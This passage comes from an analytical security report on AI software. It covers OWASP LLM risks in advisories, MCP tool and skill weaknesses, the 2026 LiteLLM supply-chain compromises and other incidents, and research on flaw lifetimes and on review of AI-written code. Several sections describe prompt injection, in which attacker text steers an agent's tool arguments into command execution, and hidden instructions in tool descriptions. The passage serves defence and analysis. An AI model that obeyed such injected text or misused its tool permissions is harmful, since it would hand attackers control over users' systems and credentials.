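| Excessive agency | The model has too much autonomy or permission | 20 |
| Prompt injection | Input manipulates the model | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Private data leaks | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use exhausts resources or money | 17 |
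| Improper output handling | A program uses the model's output without checking it | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | An attacker alters training or embedding data | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in how a system handles embeddings | 1 |

The same advisory can involve both a coding mistake and an OWASP risk, such as command injection as the mistake and prompt injection as the way an attacker reaches it. The overlaps that Shifat and colleagues publish still allow a rough split between advisories with model-specific labels and those without. Excessive agency, prompt injection and improper output handling all depend on what a model reads, writes or may do, and 29 advisories have at least one of these labels. Another eight concern poisoning and embeddings, bringing the total to 37. The other 63 have no model-specific label, so nearly two-thirds of the sample could have come from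 almost any networked software.

Of the 18 advisories on prompt injection, 13 also involve excessive agency or improper output handling, which supports the idea that connections make injection dangerous. In a typical case, text from an attacker influences the arguments a model sends to a tool, no program checks them, and the tool runs them as a command.

The figure for supply chain risk is large partly because the data come from GitHub advisories, which cover packages that other programs install. The sample probably understates prompt injection, because if the appliance maker gives its own assistant too powerful a tool, there is no public package for an advisory to cover. The study also leaves out undisclosed flaws.

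### How tool permissions have grown

Developers are connecting models to tools that can do more. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and tools that act, for example by editing files or sending email. Human experts agreed with 81% of the classifications they checked. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use over the period.

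Tools for open-ended environments, such as those that control a web browser, made up 14% of published tools but 45% of use. A browser tool is especially risky because it brings in text from strangers and can also act on that text.

Stein estimates use from downloads, which were available for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. A download doesn't show that an agent ever called the tool, and the figures leave out many ready-made connections in chatbots. The download counts are best read as a record of what developers install and try out.

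*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the public MCP registry in August 2026. The registry listed 21,643 servers, and Kraishan could scan the source code of 14,353. The scanner reported a high-severity weakness in 11.1% of the scanned servers. He checked a sample of 294 findings of all severities by hand, and 56% were correct. Adjusting for the error rate of each type of weakness lowers the high-severity figure to about 7.6%.

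Most of the rest were servers their developers had left open to the network, for example with authentication switched off. The scanner found no servers with hidden instructions in their tool descriptions, an attack researchers often demonstrate, but it would have missed disguised instructions. Many of the servers are obscure, and the median server has one star on GitHub. Among the most popular tenth, the scanner's unadjusted figure was 7.5%.

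Kraishan also compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. Most of these had reworded their description, which is often harmless. But 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name, and the protocol doesn't notify users who have already installed the server. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

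The registry keeps no record of tool definitions. A team could approve a tool that looks up orders and later receive a tool with the same name that can also change them. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding, perhaps because careless maintenance causes both. No second person checked Kraishan's labels, so the adjusted rates are approximate.

Tests of running servers give worse results. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) audited 414 MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026 and found 68 vulnerabilities. OAuth, a common standard for controlling access, was missing from 91.8% of the servers. Kraishan's much lower figure for open servers is consistent with this, because Padilla tested only servers that anyone on the internet could reach, and a server without OAuth may use another kind of key. Padilla also found 687 tools that could run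 system commands without access controls. This is more worrying because such a tool gives an attacker control of whatever the server's account can reach.

Weak access control also tends to occur alongside other problems. In *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a study of open-source MCP servers, 88% of the projects with data-handling weaknesses also had weaknesses in the protocol layer, which includes access control. This is evidence of a link only if protocol weaknesses are clearly less common in projects without data-handling weaknesses.

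Agents can also load add-ons called skills, which are packages of written instructions that may include scripts. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) analysed 31,132 skills collected in December 2025, about two months after Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began to support them. It rated 5.2% as high-severity risks. It excluded another 7,353 skills whose files were gone, some of which may have disappeared because they were malicious. *Context Matters* (2026) cites the study's finding that 26.1% had some vulnerability, and a separate analysis that found a critical flaw in 13.4% of 3,984 skills. The two analyses used different marketplaces and definitions, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

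According to *SkillProbe* (2026), the larger study found that skills with scripts were 2.12 times as likely to be vulnerable as those without. This is consistent with each added capability bringing its own flaws, but skills with scripts also contain more material for a scanner to flag.

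## Supply-chain compromises that reached AI developers in 2026

In 2026 attackers reached several AI developers through outside software they trusted. LiteLLM, an open-source library and gateway that connects programs to language models, had malicious releases in March and October. Its developers published accounts of both attacks, so readers can work out what each weak point contributed.

### Why a model gateway is a valuable target

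Suppose the appliance maker wants to use models from four providers and send each question to the cheapest one that can handle it. Each provider issues a secret key, and anyone who holds the key can use the provider's models at the company's expense. If five of the company's programs call all four providers directly, the company has 20 copies of keys to protect. It can instead use a gateway, a single server that stores the four keys and forwards each program's requests to the right provider.

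The gateway leaves fewer copies of each key to leak, and the company can cancel a key or limit spending in one place. But an intruder who takes over that server gets all four keys at once. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that a full attack using flaws in LiteLLM's gateway exposes the server's master key and the key that decrypts its stored credentials.

Attackers can also benefit from compromising LiteLLM where it runs only as a library, because the same machine often holds other secrets. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) cites a warning from the security company Socket that a compromised copy may run beside cloud credentials and database passwords. Socket says LiteLLM is downloaded about 23 million times a week.

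### March: from a security scanner to LiteLLM's users

The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source program that searches software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy as a safety check. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) and the project's own posts give this sequence:

1. **March 19.** TeamPCP, a criminal group that emerged in late 2025, used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy.
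2. **March 19 to 24.** LiteLLM's pipeline installed the malicious version automatically. It read the pipeline's secrets, including the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI.
3. **March 24, 10:39 UTC.** The attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 on PyPI, followed soon afterwards by 1.82.8.
4. **About 40 minutes later.** PyPI quarantined the package, which stopped further downloads. (Some accounts say 45 minutes.)
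5. **By 16:00 UTC.** LiteLLM's team and PyPI had deleted both releases.

The security company SOCRadar traces the whole chain to an earlier mistake, in which someone replaced a credential without fully revoking the old one. Boost Security reports that the attackers pointed 75 of the 76 version labels of Trivy's add-on for GitHub's build service to the malicious release. A team that had pinned the add-on to one of those labels, rather than to its exact contents, would still have received the malicious code.

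In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) name three weaknesses in their pipeline. They had not pinned the Trivy scanner to a specific version, so the pipeline installed the malicious version automatically. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps. The publishing credentials were long-lived, so a thief could use them later from another computer.

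Either pinning the scanner properly or running it in its own environment would probably have been enough to prevent the compromise. Pinning would have kept the scanner from changing on March 19, and a separate environment would have contained no publishing token to steal. The evidence for short-lived credentials is weaker, since an attacker who is ready can publish a package within minutes.

Dholakia and Jaff present this as their understanding three days after the attack. An earlier notice, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), suggested that the attackers might have taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. The two explanations are compatible if the attackers used a stolen token to act as the maintainer. The attackers uploaded their releases straight to PyPI, so a review of the public source code on GitHub would not have revealed the malicious code.

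LiteLLM version 1.82.7 contained malicious code hidden in the gateway program. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python ran every time it started, even for programs that never imported LiteLLM, as long as it was installed in the same Python environment. In the earlier demonstration by Gao and colleagues, a program had to import the malicious package. The LiteLLM code looked for cloud credentials, server keys and database passwords and sent them to a website that imitated LiteLLM's own.

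A mistake in the malware helped expose it. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* recounts that the start-up file launched a new copy of Python, which ran the same file and launched another. The copies filled the memory of one user's machine until it froze. The user, McMahon, traced the problem to LiteLLM and published what he found. Without the mistake, the releases might well have stayed available longer.

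Developers could also install LiteLLM indirectly, as a dependency of another package such as an agent framework. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) stresses this risk. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the image pinned its dependencies.

### How much the March attackers took

In August the security company Hudson Rock obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of 433,909 files from the attack. Help Net Security reports that Hudson Rock linked 118,829 records from build pipelines to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud service AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. That is about 48 records per domain, so there were far fewer victims than files.

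Another security company, CloudSEK, counted close to 2,500 exposed organisations in what Help Net Security calls a separate dataset, built from about 434,000 stolen files. The datasets are so similar in size that they may contain the same stolen material, in which case CloudSEK's count is not independent confirmation. CloudSEK stresses that its figure covers exposure, not confirmed break-ins. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont says he has confirmed with several affected organisations that the data are real. The theft is therefore well supported, but the total of 2,500 is an estimate.

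Matching files to owners is difficult. One record contained an email address from the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server names in it pointed to a subsidiary, AdsWizz. Many files don't identify any organisation, so some victims may not know they need to replace their credentials.

It is also uncertain how much of the archive came from LiteLLM. Hudson Rock attributes the archive to the 40 minutes when the malicious LiteLLM releases were available. But Snyk reports that the malicious Trivy release carried the same credential-stealing code and sent the stolen data to the same infrastructure. Some of the files may therefore come from teams that ran Trivy but never installed LiteLLM.

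Even so, 40 minutes can be long enough to reach many organisations, because build pipelines install packages often. A developer might update LiteLLM once a month, but a pipeline that doesn't pin its version may fetch the newest one whenever someone changes the code. The earlier formula for compromised packages, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also applies here if *n* is the number of installations at random times during the day of the attack and *p* is 40/1,440. The chance that at least one installation falls within the 40 minutes is about 3% for one installation, 25% for ten and 76% for fifty. Teams that change their code often are more likely to install a malicious release that is available only briefly, unless they have pinned their versions.

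### Signing certificates at OpenAI and a malicious Mistral package

On March 31, a week after the malicious LiteLLM releases, a compromised version of Axios entered a workflow that OpenAI used to sign its macOS applications. Axios is a JavaScript library for making web requests. Developers sign an application with a certificate so that a Mac can check who made it and whether anyone has altered it. A thief with a copy of the certificate and its private key could make a malicious program appear to come from OpenAI. This would put anyone who installs OpenAI's applications at risk, even if the thief never accessed OpenAI's models or customer records.

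In May, a compromise of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites, reached the devices of two OpenAI employees. Developers' computers often hold credentials that an attacker can use to access private code, even if the build pipeline is well protected.

As part of its response, OpenAI replaced signing certificates. This is a reasonable precaution whenever an intruder might have reached a certificate, so it does not prove that anyone stole one. Users also need to install versions of the applications signed with the new certificate.

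Many websites use Axios and TanStack, which are not AI software. This fits Cesarano and Monperrus's finding that general-purpose infrastructure makes up most of the code in an AI stack. An AI developer with perfectly secure model software would still have had to deal with both attacks.

Also in May, attackers published a malicious package under the name of the French developer Mistral AI. On May 11, researchers at Aikido Security found malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and of two packages on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identifies one of the PyPI packages as version 2.4.6 of mistralai, which Python programs use to call Mistral's models. The malicious code ran when a program imported the package.

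LiteLLM was unaffected by this attack because it doesn't use the mistralai package. It sends requests to Mistral's service through a general web library, as it does for other providers. Its developers have to write and maintain the code for these requests themselves, but they have one fewer supplier to trust.

The malicious release shows that an attacker published under Mistral's name. It is not evidence that anyone copied the company's private source code, which would require access to different systems. Any claim by attackers to have that code needs separate confirmation, such as a statement from Mistral about its repositories.

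### October: a master key that stayed valid

After the March attack, LiteLLM's team replaced the affected keys, removed about 6,000 open branches (parallel versions of the code) and rebuilt its pipeline with separate environments for different tasks. *LiteLLM*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, reports that by October releases also passed through a private repository, the pipeline signed container images, and only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish.

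Attackers got past these protections on October 21. LiteLLM's own explanation is Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, published two days later. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) sets out the dates:

1. **May 27.** Someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. It contained the master key to LiteLLM's own copy of its Agent Platform, a tool for running AI agents. The team soon noticed and overwrote the file, but did not revoke the master key.
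2. **October 10.** An attacker used the key to enter the Agent Platform and found a GitHub token that belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. With that token the attacker obtained the tokens of two engineers who maintained the code.
3. **October 21, 10:08 to 11:08 UTC.** The attacker overrode the protections on the code and pointed the release pipeline at a lookalike repository. Its name differed from the real one by a single hyphen.
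4. **11:39 to 11:46.** The pipeline published LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI and then as container images.
5. **12:06.** Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack.
6. **13:23 to 14:20.** PyPI quarantined the release, and the container labels stopped pointing to malicious images.

Early reports gave a different explanation. On October 22, Help Net Security reported that LiteLLM suspected the attacker had entered another internal system through a recently patched flaw and found the tokens in that system's logs. LiteLLM later warned that some statements in its early updates were wrong or incomplete, and it says the post by Jensen and Wang is the definitive version. Articles from the first two days are therefore still useful for when the malicious files were available, but not for how the attacker got in.

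The master key stayed valid for the 136 days between its publication and the attacker's first known use of it. The team had removed the file quickly, but anyone who had already copied the key could still use it. The key belonged to a new product, the Agent Platform, which had opened for public preview on May 8, less than three weeks before the leak, according to LiteLLM's blog. This timing is consistent with the idea that fast growth leads to mistakes, but one case can't show that the team would have been more careful with an older product.

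The GitHub token turned access to one internal tool into control of all the organisation's code. Its purpose was to let AI agents file pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone else must accept. That required only a narrow permission, but the token carried the full rights of the organisation's owner. As with the support assistant's order tool, the damage depended on the permissions of the account used for the connection.

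The approval rule failed because the team had relaxed it earlier that week to publish fixes more often. Normally an authorised engineer had to start a release and the account tied to the office laptop had to approve it. After the change, any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker held tokens for two engineers and used one engineer's to start the release and the other's to approve it.

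A two-person rule protects a release only if an attacker has to compromise the two people separately. Here one stolen token led to both of the others, so the second approval added almost no protection. The old rule might have stopped the release because it required a physical device, but the attacker also had owner rights and might have been able to change the rule. The attacker may have been waiting for such an opening since October 10, or the timing may have been a coincidence.

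The signatures added after March did not help users either, because LiteLLM's own pipeline had built and signed the malicious version.

According to Help Net Security, the container image's build records listed the lookalike repository as the source. A provenance attestation, a signed record of what a piece of software was built from and how, can expose this kind of substitution, but only if a program compares the recorded source with the exact name it expects, because a person could easily miss one hyphen.

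### What happened to the October release's users

The release was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, and the malicious container images were available for 2 hours and 34 minutes. By the formula above, an unpinned pipeline with ten random installations that day had a 53% chance of fetching the malicious package from PyPI, compared with 25% in March. Upwind reported the release 27 minutes after publication, so most of the exposure on PyPI came after that report.

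Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites an estimate by Wiz, a Google-owned security company, of about 49,000 downloads. Socket's figure of 23 million weekly downloads, if spread evenly, would mean about 237,000 in 1 hour and 44 minutes. Wiz's estimate is about a fifth of that, which suggests most installations fetched an older, pinned version. The comparison is rough because downloads vary during the day and the two companies may count them differently.

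Download counts also don't measure the number of victims, because one pipeline may download a package many times and some downloads come from security companies that want to study it. The strongest evidence of harm is Wiz's report that, within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to find out which AI models the accounts could use. Access to models was therefore at least part of what the attacker wanted.

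As in March, the malicious code ran whenever Python started. It searched for cloud credentials, logins saved in browsers, and the sign-in files of AI coding tools such as Codex and Claude. It also tried to extract credentials stored in LiteLLM gateway databases. The official container image had been safe in March, but this time it also carried the malicious code because the attacker controlled the pipeline that built it. Enterprise customers who used LiteLLM's private registry were not affected.

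LiteLLM announced changes to its release schedule on November 2. By November 15 it had also stopped using a stored key to sign releases. This removes one secret an attacker could steal, but it would not have stopped the October release. Tokens with narrower permissions and an approval that can't be given with a stolen token would better protect against a repeat of October.

### A shared evaluation contractor

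AI developers also share service suppliers. In 2026, misconfigured evaluation environments, the supposedly isolated systems in which developers test their models, affected several AI developers. Tests for Meta and Google involved the same contractor, Irregular. If a contractor uses the same setup for several clients, one mistake can expose all of them, much as one malicious package can reach many users. Sharing a contractor does not prove that the contractor made the mistake, since a client may have chosen or approved the settings. When one client finds a problem, the others need to know quickly because their tests may have the same weakness. They could not identify this shared risk from a list of software dependencies, which does not include contractors.

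### Where the LiteLLM attacks could have stopped

The timelines of the two LiteLLM attacks are detailed enough to match each entry point with the missing control. The last column gives the control most likely to have stopped the attack at that point.

| Entry point | Time open | Access gained | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: malicious Trivy release in LiteLLM's pipeline | At most 5 days before the attackers used the stolen token | Token for publishing on PyPI | Pin the scanner's exact contents, or run it away from publishing credentials |
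| March: two malicious LiteLLM releases | About 40 minutes | Credentials on machines that installed them | Pin LiteLLM, or wait before taking new releases |
| October: master key in a public file | 136 days until first known use | LiteLLM's Agent Platform | Revoke the key as soon as it leaks |
| October: owner's GitHub token in the Agent Platform | 11 days from theft to malicious release | All of LiteLLM's repositories, then two engineers' tokens | Limit the token to proposing changes |
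| October: relaxed approval rule | A few days at most | Permission to publish a release | Require approval from a separate physical device |
| October: malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI; 2 hours 34 minutes as container images | Credentials on machines that ran it | Pin packages and images to exact contents, or wait before taking new releases |

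## Why complex and recently changed code holds more flaws

In both LiteLLM attacks, intruders used stolen credentials to publish malicious code, which didn't require a coding mistake in LiteLLM itself. Other attackers look for accidental coding mistakes, such as the one in vLLM's image handling. Security experts often call complexity the enemy of security, and they distrust frequent changes because each one can add a mistake. Researchers have tested both ideas by checking whether complex or heavily edited code later needed more security fixes.

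### Tests on Firefox and the Linux kernel

In *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*, Shin, Meneely and colleagues (2011) studied the Firefox browser and the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. They calculated 28 measures of three types for the source files. Complexity measures included a file's length and its connections to other code. Churn measures counted how often developers changed the file and how many lines they added or deleted. Developer-activity measures included the number of people who changed it.

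The researchers counted a file as vulnerable if developers fixed a vulnerability in it after release. Fewer than 1.4% of files in each project met this definition. For Firefox, the researchers combined 34 releases into groups of three, trained a statistical model on three consecutive groups and tested it on the next. They had only one release of the kernel, with 258 known vulnerabilities, so they trained on nine-tenths of its files and tested on the rest.

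Recall is the share of vulnerable files that a model flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless files that it flags. The researchers wanted recall of at least 70% and a false-alarm rate of at most 25%.

| Measures in the model | Recall, Firefox | False alarms, Firefox | Known flaws per line in flagged files, Firefox (average = 1) | The same, Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn, developer activity, or all three types | 68–88% | 17–26% | 1.2–1.7 | 1.4 or more |
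| Complexity only | 76–86% | 22–34% | 1.0–1.1 | 1.1 |

The last two columns are not in the study but follow from its figures on how much reading each model saves. For example, if the files a model flags contain half of a program's lines and 70% of its known flaws, they have 1.4 times the program's average number of known flaws per line.

Complex files contain more flaws mainly because they are long. An engineer who reads files flagged for complexity finds hardly more flaws per thousand lines than one who picks files at random, while one who reads files flagged for churn or developer activity finds about 20% to 70% more. On the kernel, the models based only on complexity missed the researchers' target in all 100 tests.

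Most single measures also did poorly. Only five of the 28 met the target in at least half of the Firefox tests, and on the kernel, only the number of developers who had changed a file did so. Shin and colleagues call it dangerous to rely on a single measure. The number of changes to a file did meet the target in every Firefox test, and no combination of measures was noticeably better than the best single ones, but a team can't know beforehand which measure will work for its own project.

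Even a good model flags mostly harmless files, because vulnerable ones are rare. Suppose a project has 10,000 files, of which 140 are vulnerable. A model with 80% recall finds 112 of them. With a 25% false-alarm rate, it also flags 2,465 of the 9,860 harmless files, so only 4.3% of the flagged files are vulnerable. In the actual tests, this share, called precision, was below 5%. For one Firefox release, the combined model flagged about 2,640 files, which would take an engineer more than seven years to inspect at one file every day.

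### A test on Windows Vista

Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams (2010), in *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack*, ran a similar test on Windows Vista, which has more than 40 million lines of code. They studied its binaries, the compiled files that make up the operating system, and counted one as vulnerable if Microsoft changed it in a security update after release.

Nearly all the measures rose with the number of vulnerabilities, but only weakly. The number of edits had the highest correlation, 0.29 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.28 for both the number of lines and total complexity, and 0.25 for the amount of changed code. A correlation of 0.29 accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in how binaries rank by number of vulnerabilities. Some measures of how Microsoft organised its staff correlated with vulnerabilities about as strongly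 as the measures of code did.

The researchers then trained models on two-thirds of the binaries and tested them on the rest, repeating this for 100 random splits. At best, about two-thirds of the flagged binaries were vulnerable, but the model that combined all the measures found only about one in five of the vulnerable binaries.

These results look like the reverse of those for Firefox and Linux, where recall was high and precision very low. Much of the difference probably comes from the method. Shin and colleagues trained their models on equal numbers of vulnerable and harmless files, which makes a model flag files more readily. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the real proportions, so their models flagged a binary only on strong evidence. Binaries are also much larger than source files, so an engineer may still have to read a huge amount of code after a correct warning.

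A model based only on which other components each binary used, without its size or edits, did better. Its median recall was 40%, with a precision of 60%. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that these connections indicate what a binary does, since programs that use the internet share certain components and face similar attacks. They recommend adding attack surface measurements to future models.

This result also suggests another explanation for the link between churn and flaws. Developers may often edit code that handles outside input because customers want new features there, and attackers and security researchers examine the same code most closely. Frequently edited code would then have more known flaws partly because people search it harder. All these studies count only known vulnerabilities, so they can't separate this effect from flaws that the edits caused.

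### How flaws get past reviewers

Studies of individual changes give better evidence that edits and complexity cause some of the flaws. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared 516 code reviews in which someone noticed a security defect with 374 in which the reviewers approved a change that contained one. The reviews came from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system.

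Reviewers were more likely to miss a defect when the change spread over more directories and when the file already had a long history of changes. They tended to notice mistakes visible in a few lines, such as a wrong buffer size, but more often missed those that can only be spotted with knowledge of distant code, such as mistakes in how long a piece of memory stays in use or how the system checks a user's identity. A complex program has more of these connections between distant parts of the code, so its reviewers are likely to miss more defects.

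More experienced reviewers also missed more defects, which surprised the researchers. This may be because busy projects send these reviewers the hardest changes, or too many changes.

A flaw may also build up over several changes that each look harmless. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* (Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues, 2023) found that developers made at least four contributing changes on average before a vulnerability existed. A reviewer who reads only the latest change therefore sees only part of the mistake. Most of the contributing changes came from developers with a heavy workload, often during maintenance.

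For example, one engineer at the appliance maker might write a function that assumes every repair note is under 500 characters, because the website enforces that limit. A year later, a colleague removes the limit so that customers can describe a fault in more detail. The change is one line long and looks correct, but the function now receives notes that are too long for it.

Security fixes carry the same risk because they also change the code. In *Process-based Indicators of Vulnerability Re-Introducing Code Changes*, Shimmi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) traced the history of ImageMagick, a program for editing images, and found 76 publicly recorded vulnerabilities whose fixes introduced new flaws. In one case the new flaw lasted 313 days, through 1,094 further changes and six releases.

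The researchers meant to leave out fixes that were merely incomplete, but their 313-day example looks like one. The developers reserved a little more memory to prevent an overflow, but some images could still cause it. The count of 76 may therefore include old flaws that were only partly fixed. Since the study covers a single project, it shows that fixes can go wrong but not how often this happens elsewhere.

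### How long flaws stay in the code

If code changes introduce flaws that engineers gradually remove, older code should contain fewer. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimates how quickly engineers remove them, using 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects written mainly in C and C++. It defines a vulnerability's lifetime as the time from the change that introduced it to the change that fixed it. Users remain exposed after that until they install the fix.

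The date a flaw was introduced is usually harder to find than the date it was fixed. The researchers estimated it by taking a weighted average of the dates when developers had last edited the lines around each fix. They tested the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origin was already known. Individual estimates of how long a flaw had existed were often wrong by years, but on average they were only 117 days too long, so the method works for large groups.

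The mean lifetime was 1,501 days, or about 4.1 years. It varied a great deal between projects:

| Project | What it is | Mean lifetime in days |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | Web browser | 758 |
| FFmpeg | Video library, used by vLLM | 1,092 |
| Linux | Operating system kernel | 1,733 |
| OpenSSL | Encryption library | 2,602 |
| Tcpdump | Network monitoring tool | 3,169 |

The lifetimes closely follow an exponential distribution, the pattern that describes radioactive decay. In this pattern, a flaw has the same chance of being fixed in the next month whether it is one year old or five. If the mean lifetime is λ, the share of flaws left after *t* years is:

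e^(−t/λ)

In 2024 Google's security engineers used this formula to compare old and new code. With the study's mean flaw lifetime of 4.1 years, the share of flaws left after five years is e^(−5/4.1), or about 0.30, so new code has about 3.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. With the 2.5-year mean that Google uses for Android and Chromium, the share is e^(−5/2.5), or about 0.135, and new code has about 7.4 times as many.

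These ratios assume that the old code had as many flaws per line when it was new as today's code does. They also leave out flaws that nobody ever finds.

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerable code is younger than the average code in a project, which supports the claim that flaws become less common as code ages. Google writes that the study found the vast majority of vulnerabilities in new or recently modified code, but that goes beyond what the study measured. Flaws have a mean lifetime of 4.1 years, so developers fix only about 22% within a year of introducing them, and half survive for more than 2.8 years.

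Rewriting a program can therefore make it less secure for a while. Suppose a module of the support assistant had ten flaws when it was new. If flaws last 2.5 years on average, one or two would remain after five years. If the company then replaced the module with new code of the same size and quality, the module would have ten flaws again. A rewrite makes more sense if the new design prevents whole classes of mistakes or removes code that nobody needs.

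### What faster growth does to the average

The same formula estimates how growth affects a whole program. Neither Google's post nor the lifetime study contains this calculation, which is a simple extension of their model.

If the amount of code has long grown at a steady rate *g*, the share of today's code that is *a* years old is proportional to e^(−ga). For every line of that age, the flaws left are e^(−a/λ) of those in new code. Multiplying the two and adding up over all ages gives the average number of flaws per line, relative to new code:

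g / (g + 1/λ)

The growth rate is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by the doubling time in years. With a mean lifetime of 2.5 years, 1/λ is 0.4:

| Code doubles every | Growth rate *g* | Average flaws per line (new code = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| 3 years | 0.231 | 0.37 |
| 1 year | 0.693 | 0.63 |

A program that doubles in size every year has about 2.8 times as many flaws per line as one that doubles every six years, even if both teams write equally good code. A smaller share of the fast-growing program's code is old enough for people to have had time to correct it.

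The result depends on code growing steadily and only by addition, with no old code deleted or rewritten. It also depends on the quality of new code staying constant and on a faster pace not slowing engineers in finding old flaws. If hurried engineers write worse code or spend less time on repairs, the difference will be larger than 2.8.

The mean lifetime is also uncertain. Researchers can measure it only for flaws that someone has found, and in a growing program those tend to be young, so the true mean is probably longer. If the mean is 4.1 years instead of 2.5, the first and last rows of the table become 0.32 and 0.74, and their ratio falls from 2.8 to 2.3.

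Growth also has a limited effect on the average in this model, because the average can never exceed the level of new code. Even if the slower program started to grow extremely fast, its average could rise only from 0.22 towards 1, a factor of about 4.5. The total number of flaws has no such limit, because it also rises with the amount of code.

Many AI programs, such as the model servers that Yang and colleagues describe, are too young to have much old code. If a program started from nothing two years ago and its developers added the same amount of code each month, its average would be 0.69, slightly higher than in the last row of the table.

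Better tools for finding flaws would shorten a flaw's mean lifetime, but they help less when code grows quickly, because new code arrives faster than engineers can correct it. If the tools halved the lifetime from 2.5 years to 1.25, average flaw density would fall by 44% in the program that doubles every six years and by 27% in the one that doubles every year.

Around 2016, many open-source projects adopted modern fuzzing, which automatically feeds unusual input to a program. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no resulting drop in the lifetime of memory flaws in Linux, the kind that fuzzing mainly finds. Fuzzing may still have helped, because a new tool can uncover very old flaws, which raises the average lifetime of the flaws fixed that year.

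### AI-written code

Language models let developers write code much faster, which could increase the number of flaws either because developers add more code of the same quality or because the code gets worse. There is much better evidence that developers add more code than that its quality falls.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code repositories from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use. The true share is higher, because developers can paste in code from a model without leaving a trace.

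*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company before and after it gave its developers a "2x mandate". Pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times their earlier level. Those written with AI were also larger, with a median of 66 changed lines versus 41 for the others.

The company's human reviewers did not keep up. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. If these figures and the 1.8-fold increase cover about the same period, people reviewed nearly 40% more pull requests per developer, but the number that no person reviewed grew about fivefold.

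The signs of lower quality are weaker. The share of pull requests that the company accepted barely changed. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, but the number of pull requests rose more, so reverts per pull request fell by about a fifth. There was no sign that the average change had become worse.

However, reverts are weak evidence about security. Developers usually undo a change because it visibly breaks something, while a security flaw may cause no trouble until an attacker uses it. Flaws have a mean lifetime of 4.1 years, so developers find and fix only about 11% of new ones within six months. Most flaws in code from early 2026 would still be undiscovered that autumn, whether a person or a model wrote the code. Early counts of vulnerabilities in AI-written code will therefore be too low, and a fair comparison has to use human-written code of the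 same age.

A rough calculation shows how more changes and less human review might combine. Suppose, for illustration, that human reviewers catch half the flaws in the changes they read and AI reviewers catch none. About 56% of flaws would get through when people review 89% of changes, and 66% when they review 68%. That relative rise of 19%, combined with 1.8 times as many changes, means about 2.1 times as many flaws get through per developer. Most of the increase comes from the larger number of changes. If AI reviewers were as good as people, only the increase from the number of changes would remain, and it could be smaller still if they caught flaws that people miss.

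The decline in human review is clearer in some cases than in others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and that the rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for who contributed the changes, which suggests that a few very active people caused it. The rate was lowest for "fleet operators", presumably people who run many coding agents at once, where it fell below 30%, or to 40% when the researchers followed the same active repositories throughout. But only about half of these people's changes received a human review in early 2024, before they used such agents, so the agents can't explain the whole difference.

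Developers also seem to choose which AI changes to check. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that sometimes accept changes without review. These projects skipped review for 69% of agents' tests, 41% of their refactorings (changes meant to reorganise code without altering what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For changes by people, the rates ranged from 8% to 14%.

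Skipping review of a test is fairly safe, because tests usually don't run in the finished product. It is riskier to skip review of refactorings and bug fixes, because they can introduce new flaws. For example, a refactoring may move or remove a check that code elsewhere relies on.

### Why Android's memory flaws fell while its code grew

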